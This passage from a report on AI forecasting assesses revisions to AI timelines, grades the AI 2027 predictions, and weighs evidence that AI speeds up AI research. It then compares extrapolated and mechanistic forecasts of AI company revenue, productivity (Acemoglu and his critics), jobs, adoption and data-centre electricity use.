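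The largest change in forecasts came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They meant a system that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously expected it soonest of the group, and his model gave a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with moving the forecast earlier but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

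Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, before it began to move earlier. Forecasts should change with the evidence, but a reader who followed these models would have seen forecasts of 2027, then the early 2030s, then 2027 again within 20 months. The published ranges were a better guide than the central dates. In December 2025 Lifland's 80 per cent range for the automated coder ran from 2027 to 2085.

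### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario included checkable predictions for 2025 and 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares those for 2025 with what happened.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
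| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The graders compared each quantity's rate of change with the rate in the scenario, averaged the results within categories, and concluded that progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's final year, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Most of the qualitative predictions were correct, including that coding agents would work more independently and that few people would use the available personal assistants.

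The 65 per cent figure depends on how the graders averaged the results. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 per cent and the median 84. The graders reasonably rejected equal weighting because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computation. The grade for time horizons depends even more on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical model run that matches the story, but at 66 per cent of the pace on the published chart, which contained an error. An outside grader would probably have used the chart.

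A comparison with simple forecasts would have made AI 2027's accuracy easier to judge. The SWE-bench Verified score started at 72 per cent, so a forecast of no change would have missed the mid-2025 score by 2.5 points, while AI 2027 missed it by 10.5 points. AI 2027 did much better on revenue, where a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace predicted in AI 2027. They also recorded clear misses for mid-2026. As far as they could tell, the Chinese government had not merged its AI companies into one project, and leading American companies had not secured themselves against top criminal hackers. AI 2027 was right that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind; one measure puts the gap at seven months. On the whole, it described the direction of events well but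 somewhat overestimated their speed. However, its forecasters are grading their own work, and its most important predictions are for 2027.

### Evidence for the feedback loop

Every model since Davidson's assumes that better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The equation for algorithmic progress at the start of this report shows what the loop requires. Let E stand for all research effort, and suppose that AI does the research, so that E grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

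A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, ideas get harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows unless computation keeps growing. Davidson's 1.25 is the ratio λ/β, which is slightly above 1, so progress in his model accelerates.

Small differences in how AI's contribution to research grows have large effects on these forecasts. In the AI 2027 model, once AI does all the research, each doubling of its contribution takes about 70 per cent as long as the last. In the typical run of the newer AI Futures Model, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take about three months in the AI 2027 model and 26 months in the newer one. In 38 per cent of the newer model's runs, the doublings still get faster.

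The first evidence on whether AI speeds up research came from a randomised trial by METR, which found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. METR later found a speed-up of 4 to 20 per cent, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Surveys at Anthropic gave much higher figures, rising from 1.25 times in September 2025 to 4 times in April 2026. But these surveys covered different groups of staff, and METR has found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

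In November 2026 METR also guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration, roughly a doubling of its pace, came from AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level reached five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario.

The December 2025 revision's largest single change was to reduce the help that AI is assumed to give before it can do all the coding. If METR is right, the original estimate of that help was closer. The old model did contain mistakes about diminishing returns, but correcting them moved the forecast further from what METR found. METR's finding also surprised other specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

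METR's result is strong evidence that AI now speeds up research at one company, but weaker evidence of how much, because the 80 per cent is a guess and Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also found slow growth on OpenAI's real research tasks, well below what AI 2027 had projected.

Nobody has yet measured whether the loop will keep accelerating. METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop it, but Anthropic removed the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check METR's finding. A 1.7-fold speed-up is also possible when β is larger than λ, in which case AI's help speeds up progress only temporarily.

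The AI Futures Model treats research taste as the most important part of the loop once AI can do the coding. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, a test of research taste in which P-Zero Research gave AI systems and 24 human experts eight tasks from real AI development, such as preparing training data. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt, and scores had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. After seeing early results from P-Zero Research, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting their results, but not choosing which problem to work on, which an AI system would also have to do well to replace a company's researchers.

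## Forecasts of AI revenue, adoption, output and electricity use

Benchmarks and models of AI research concern what AI systems can do. The economic effects of these systems also depend on what people pay for and how they use it. Forecasters can extrapolate from past data, such as revenue, or base their forecasts on the tasks AI can do, the savings it brings and the equipment it needs.

### Revenue in 2025

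The people who forecast benchmark scores fairly well for AI Digest at the end of 2024 also forecast the combined revenue run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for December 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

About half of the miss came from an old starting figure. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at $6.4 billion ($5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic). The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is $21.8 billion.

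The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many forecasters who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even with the updated starting figure, tripling gives only $19.2 billion.

Some forecasters may have thought the question was about total revenue during 2025, which would be much lower than the December run rate. Ajeya Cotra misread it that way, and her forecast of about $17 billion was close to the total. But she writes on Planned Obsolescence that she had probably multiplied the survey's starting figure, so the misreading probably made no difference. Of the 33 forecasters who gave reasons, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two referred to revenue for the full year.

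Forecasting each company's run rate separately would have helped. Anthropic's had grown about tenfold in 2024, while OpenAI's had roughly tripled. Another year of growth at those rates would give $9 billion for Anthropic and $16.5 billion for OpenAI, or $25.5 billion together. As with the cost of wind power, a trend fitted to the total doesn't account for parts that change at different rates. But Anthropic was still small then, and a forecaster could reasonably have doubted that it would grow tenfold again.

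The AI 2027 scenario came closer, with a revenue figure for a fictional leading company about 10 per cent below OpenAI's actual run rate. But that figure covered only one company, and the scenario came out in April 2025, when several more months of data were available.

### The run rates of 2026

Forecasts for 2026 are harder to score because the two largest companies count their sales differently.

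| Company | Date | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 September | $71 billion | Company disclosure |
| Anthropic | 31 October | $81 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI | September | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, since corrected |
| OpenAI | 30 September | About $50 billion | Press report of investor documents |
| OpenAI | 30 November | About $50 billion | Press report |

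The Anthropic figures appear in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) attributes the later figure to a filing with the US securities regulator. The $70 billion figure for OpenAI comes from the Axios report *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). Within two weeks, the Financial Times reported a figure $20 billion lower, based on documents OpenAI gave its investors.

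Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* explains that Anthropic's revenue figure includes sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI's excludes them. Investors had tried to put OpenAI's figure on the same basis as Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow over the next two months and that its quarterly performance was almost 20 per cent below its internal projections. Even a company with full knowledge of its customers and prices can miss its projections by that much.

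The latest revenue figures total $131 billion, excluding xAI. If revenue tripled again from $30.4 billion, it would reach $91 billion in December 2026. If it repeated the 4.8-fold growth of 2025, it would reach about $145 billion. Cotra's median forecast was $110 billion, with a 60 per cent range of $60 billion to $300 billion.

Assuming that last year's growth will repeat therefore looks like the best of these rules, although the December figures aren't available yet. Counting OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own would add roughly $20 billion, which would already put the total above $145 billion. A forecaster therefore has to specify the accounting rule as well as the growth rate.

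The total also doesn't show that Anthropic's growth slowed. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly 14 times as high as a year earlier. But *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter growth at about 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from more than 140 per cent in the second. The OpenAI figure in that headline comes from one unnamed source.

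In response, investors cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). If the forecasts were for run-rate revenue, Anthropic had passed that figure by the end of October.

### From $20 billion to $100 trillion

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extended the revenue trend much further. It started from about $20 billion for a leading AI company and used growth of 4.1-fold a year, a rate from Epoch AI's data. Reaching $100 trillion, which is most of the world's current output, requires 5,000 times as much revenue:

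log(5,000)/log(4.1) = 6.0 years

That gives a date around the end of 2031. The group puts some weight on this forecast because AI could in principle do every kind of work, but not much, because every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off. Revenue trends also change often, and nobody knows what level of revenue would show that AI can do everything people can.

The last steps of the extrapolation are the least believable. At 4.1-fold annual growth, AI companies' revenue would rise from $24 trillion to $100 trillion in the final year, or from about a fifth of today's world output to most of it.

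Computing costs provide a rough mechanistic check on what a revenue forecast would require. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic earned $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computation in the third quarter of 2026. At the same ratio, $100 trillion of revenue would require about $59 trillion of spending on computation a year, though the ratio could change a great deal.

Anthropic aims for $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028, which implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year from October 2026. If its run rate kept growing at the trend rate of 4.1-fold a year, it would reach about $850 billion by the middle of 2028.

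### Acemoglu's calculation

Economists have mostly forecast AI's effect on output mechanistically, by estimating what share of the economy's tasks AI can help with and how much it saves on each.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, if tasks that make up 10 per cent of the economy become 20 per cent cheaper, the economy can produce about 2 per cent more from the same labour and capital, which economists call a rise in total factor productivity (TFP). The theorem is an approximation for small changes.

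Acemoglu needs four numbers:

- Tasks worth 19.9 per cent of output are exposed to AI, meaning that it could save a lot of time on them. This comes from the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.
- Companies will find it profitable to use AI on 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues.
- AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs on those tasks, the average from one experiment on writing and one study of customer support.
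- Labour makes up 53.5 per cent of the cost of the tasks.

He multiplies them:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

So AI raises TFP by 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71 per cent.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. People can quickly tell whether a short text is good, for example. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success for an AI system to learn from. If a quarter of the affected tasks are of this harder kind and AI saves only a quarter as much on them, the gain falls to about 0.54 per cent, close to the 0.53 per cent in his adjusted estimate.

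### The same formula with other numbers

Economists who accept the formula get very different answers depending on the inputs they choose. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) replaced most of Acemoglu's inputs with other published estimates. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) kept his exposure figure but used a projection of the productivity gains workers will get from better models.

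| Estimate | Exposed | Worth automating | Saving or gain | Labour share | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, central | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest | 68% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 12.4% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 19.9% | Not included | 175% | 57% | 20% |

Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is ten times Acemoglu's. On a logarithmic scale, almost half of the difference comes from exposure, because Aghion and Bunel use a study that scored the abilities each job needs instead of its tasks. Another third comes from the share of exposed tasks worth automating. They object that Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent for this share assumes AI will get no cheaper in ten years. In Svanberg and colleagues' model, the share is about half if computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year.

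This is a good objection, since falling prices are among the better-documented facts about AI. But it still relies on a trend in the cost of computation to supply one part of the mechanism.

The 20 per cent estimate is much weaker. It leaves out the share of exposed tasks worth automating, which amounts to assuming that companies will use AI on all of them. It also treats a 175 per cent productivity gain as a cost saving. Producing 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64 per cent. With that saving the formula gives 7.2 per cent, and including Acemoglu's 23 per cent for the share worth automating lowers the result to 1.7 per cent.

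Other estimates fall in between. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief build on Acemoglu's method and get 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, according to an abstract quoted in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic got 0.7 to 1.8 points using records of how people use Claude. Haskel and Corrado report that published projections for labour productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year. Most of those projections use this kind of task accounting.

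Aghion and Bunel also made a much simpler estimate by assuming that AI will raise growth as much as an earlier technology did. European productivity growth was 1.3 percentage points higher in the 1920s, when electricity spread through factories, than before the First World War. American growth was 0.8 points higher in 1996–2007, when computers and the internet spread, than in the decade before. The resulting estimate is 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, a much narrower range than the 0.07 to 1.24 from their formula.

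The narrow range is misleading because the two technologies chosen were both successes. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam never added much more than 0.4 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, and added almost nothing in its first half-century. The simple method also attributes the whole rise in growth to one technology.

Jonathan Haskel's estimate extends the recent trend in investment in software, research and data, which is closer to AI itself. According to MS2Discovery's notice of a talk he gave, the result is up to 1 percentage point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

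### Tasks AI can't do yet

Erdil thinks Acemoglu's calculation suits AI that is just a better language model, but not AI that learns to do new kinds of tasks. Acemoglu's exposure figure is based on 2023 technology, so a higher figure for 2034 would be reasonable.

Still, greater exposure alone doesn't change the result very much. If every task in the economy were exposed and the other three numbers stayed the same, the gain would be 3.3 per cent over ten years. To predict a transformed economy, Erdil also has to assume that AI is worth using on most tasks and saves much more than 27 per cent. Those changes are too large for Hulten's theorem, so a forecaster needs a different model, such as GATE, which calculates output after full automation.

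Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out the gains from machines improving after they take over a task. Jones and Tonetti show that when companies automate a task gradually, they switch at the point where machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. If 4.6 per cent of the economy (0.199 × 0.23) moved to machines that improve 3 points a year faster, productivity growth would rise by about 0.14 points a year. That is twice Acemoglu's estimate, with the same assumptions about which tasks AI will do.

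Acemoglu replies to the optimists that a ten-year forecast should rest on what AI has been shown to do and on how quickly companies change. He doesn't rule out that AI will speed up science, but doubts that this will have large effects within the decade. In an interview in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says nobody yet knows what applications or new tasks for people will come from generative AI.

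His calculation is mechanistic, but Erdil calls it extrapolation. Both descriptions are fair, because the formula is a theory of how savings on tasks add up to output, and its inputs are based on the AI of the early 2020s.

### What the productivity figures can settle

Acemoglu's ten years run until 2034, but part of the period has passed. Since 1947, American productivity growth has averaged about 2 per cent a year, with large swings from one year to the next. Suppose growth in a single year typically differs from its average by 1 percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. To tell an effect of 0.68 points from one of 0.07, a forecaster needs enough years for the difference to be twice the typical error in the average:

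(2 × 1/0.61)² ≈ 11 years

Figures up to late 2026 therefore can't show whether Acemoglu's estimate or Aghion and Bunel's is more accurate, but they can be used to test the largest estimates. An extra 3.5 points a year from 2024 onwards would have taken American growth above 5 per cent, but growth in 2024 and 2025 was roughly 2 to 3 per cent. The 3.5-point estimate can now be right only if most of the effect comes late in the decade.

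That argument has a historical precedent. Factories took about thirty years to benefit from electricity because they first had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines with a small motor for each one, and then rearrange the building. A slow start is therefore consistent with either a small or a large final effect.

Even a clear jump in productivity would not settle the longer-run forecast. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions like the light bulb, which raised output per hour once, from technologies that keep raising it, but the two look the same in the data for several years.

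### From exposure to jobs

Many employment forecasts also rely on exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. A high score means that AI could save time on a task, but not that anyone will use it or that the employer will need fewer people. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) adds that the benefit of higher productivity may go to customers instead of the companies that supply the AI.

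Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish surveys about chatbots to official data on pay and hours in jobs highly exposed to AI. Workers reported saving about 3 per cent of their time. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), which reviews the evidence, notes that the effects on earnings and hours were small, even though experiments on single tasks had found large gains.

In the United States, AI exposure scores have predicted where some effects would appear. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. The scores helped rank occupations but did little to predict how many jobs would be lost, or that the youngest workers would be hit hardest. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as the end of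 the technology companies' hiring boom after the pandemic.

Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk is even harder to score, because they gave no date beyond "perhaps a decade or two". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made a dated forecast in 2016 that did badly. He said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. AI had become good at reading many kinds of scan, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, hospitals wanted doctors to check the results, and demand for scans rose.

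### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a general explanation for such cases in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. The other stages depend on people, companies and laws, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades.

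They expect the slowest progress where mistakes can do serious harm. Their example is a tool for detecting sepsis that American hospitals had bought from Epic, a medical records company. It missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Such failures lead hospitals and regulators to demand more evidence, which takes time to gather no matter how good the next model is.

They also question figures that seem to show fast adoption. One survey found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Counting everyone who has ever used a tool exaggerates its effect on output.

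The best evidence for their argument comes from software, where AI has improved most. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

A simple model of bottlenecks can connect the first two numbers. Suppose a share s of the work in a release is writing code, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

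1/(1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is 36 per cent. The figures are therefore consistent with coding being just over a third of the work, with the rest being deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. Even if AI made coding infinitely fast, releases would rise by only 56 per cent unless the other work also sped up.

Other possible explanations are that developers write more code that they throw away, or work on larger releases. The bottleneck model, like Acemoglu's, also assumes that the list of tasks AI can help with is fixed, but an AI system that could also test and review software would raise s.

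Revenue is the main evidence against slow diffusion, because companies that change slowly were not expected to raise their spending on AI more than fourfold a year. But spending may be concentrated. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue can grow rapidly when a few technology firms buy enormous amounts of computation, even if most companies hardly change.

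### Adoption curves

Adoption has one advantage for forecasters because many earlier technologies spread along similar curves. In 1957 Zvi Griliches showed that the spread of hybrid corn in American states followed S-shaped statistical curves. He then used a mechanism, the profitability of the new seed, to explain why the curves' parameters differed. Farmers switched faster and more completely where the seed was more profitable.

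The US Census Bureau has asked companies about AI since September 2023, when 3.7 per cent reported using it to produce goods or services. By February 2024 the share was 5.4 per cent. Companies' plans implied that it would reach 6.6 per cent by the autumn, but the actual share was about 6 per cent.

An S-curve fitted to the first five months would have done worse over a longer period. The ratio of users to non-users was growing about 2.6-fold a year, which would have put the share of users at 20 per cent by September 2025. The actual share was about 10 per cent.

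In a fit to the full two years, the ratio grew 1.7-fold a year. The Census Bureau then widened its question to cover use in any part of the business, and the reported share jumped to 18 per cent. It rose to 22 per cent over the next eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. Starting from 18 per cent, the two-year S-curve gives 24 per cent for the end of that period and a straight line gives 20. Both forecasts were reasonably close over so short a time, and the change in the question's wording mattered more than either.

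An S-curve also needs a ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early data. The table extends the growth from 18 to 22 per cent under two assumptions.

| Highest share companies ever reach | One year later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 65% |
| 30% | 26% | 30% |

A forecaster who wants to estimate the ceiling on AI adoption has to ask which companies have a use for AI, which is a question about mechanism. Waiting for more adoption data doesn't help much. In 1990 Vijay Mahajan, Eitan Muller and Frank Bass, marketing researchers who worked on diffusion models, warned that by the time there are enough observations to estimate a diffusion curve well, it is too late to forecast with it.

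### Electricity before the AI boom

Data centres offer the longest test of the four, because forecasters have both counted their equipment and extended their total electricity use since the 1990s. The mechanistic method multiplies a few quantities:

E = N × P × u × 8,760 × PUE

N is the number of servers, P is the power each draws at full load, u is the average load as a fraction of full load, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the whole site's electricity use divided by that of its computers, and it accounts for cooling and other overheads. A million AI chips that each draw 1 kilowatt at full load, running at an average of 80 per cent load with a PUE of 1.2, use 8.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

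In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used 8 per cent of American electricity, and that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. Their estimate had a sensible structure but unrealistic inputs, such as the assumption that a typical personal computer and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that they had overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold.

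Extrapolating total electricity use worked poorly for American data centres after 2006. They used about 61 TWh that year, roughly twice as much as in 2000. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that they would use 125 TWh in 2011 if historical trends continued, or 107 TWh if recent efficiency gains continued. Berkeley Lab later estimated that they used about 67 TWh in 2010. The agency had also built scenarios by adding up the effects of specific measures, such as switching off unused servers and improving cooling, and the outcome fell within the range of those scenarios.

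The gap between the methods was widest in the following decade. Eric Masanet and colleagues counted equipment worldwide and found that data centres' electricity use rose only 6 per cent between 2010 and 2018, to about 205 TWh, while computing rose more than sixfold. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler had extrapolated past trends in data traffic and efficiency, and projected that information technology could use 21 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030, or 51 per cent in their worst case. Companies were moving work from half-empty server rooms to large, efficient sites, a shift that showed up in equipment counts but not in traffic trends.

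### Electricity after the AI boom

Forecasts based on equipment counts later failed too. In 2016 Berkeley Lab projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014. Its 2024 report found that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018, and 176 TWh by 2023. A trend line did no better when growth sped up, since extending the growth from 2014 to 2018 gives about 107 TWh for 2023.

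Part of the change was foreseeable. If a site lowers its PUE from 2 to 1.25, its total electricity use falls by 37.5 per cent. PUE can't go below 1, so further improvement can save at most another 20 per cent of the remaining use. Someone who broke down total electricity use in 2018 could therefore tell that PUE improvements, one reason demand had stayed flat, were running out. But the main cause of the increase was a surge in orders for power-hungry AI chips, and there was no sign of that surge in a list of the equipment in data centres in 2016.

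For the years ahead, the two methods now roughly agree.

| Forecast | Equipment-based | Extending recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2028 | 325–580 TWh | 410 TWh |
| World, 2030 | 945 TWh | 820 TWh |

The American range is from Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, and the trend beside it uses the 2018 to 2023 growth rate of 18 per cent a year. The world forecast is the main case in the International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. The world trend starts from the agency's estimate of 415 TWh for 2024 and uses its recent growth rate of about 12 per cent a year.

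These forecasts will be hard to score because nobody meters all data centres, and even past totals are estimated from equipment counts. Berkeley Lab estimated 2014 use at 70 TWh in its 2016 report and lowered that to 58 TWh in its 2024 report. This 17 per cent cut is slightly larger in proportion than the gap between the two world forecasts.

Counting equipment is most useful for forecasts of the next year or two, which can use orders and construction plans. That information quickly becomes less reliable for later years. Anthropic, for example, has $70.7 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, due in the year from October 2026, and $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. But from 2027 it can cancel its lease of computing power from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, so part of the electricity use implied by the longer contracts depends on whether its revenue keeps growing.
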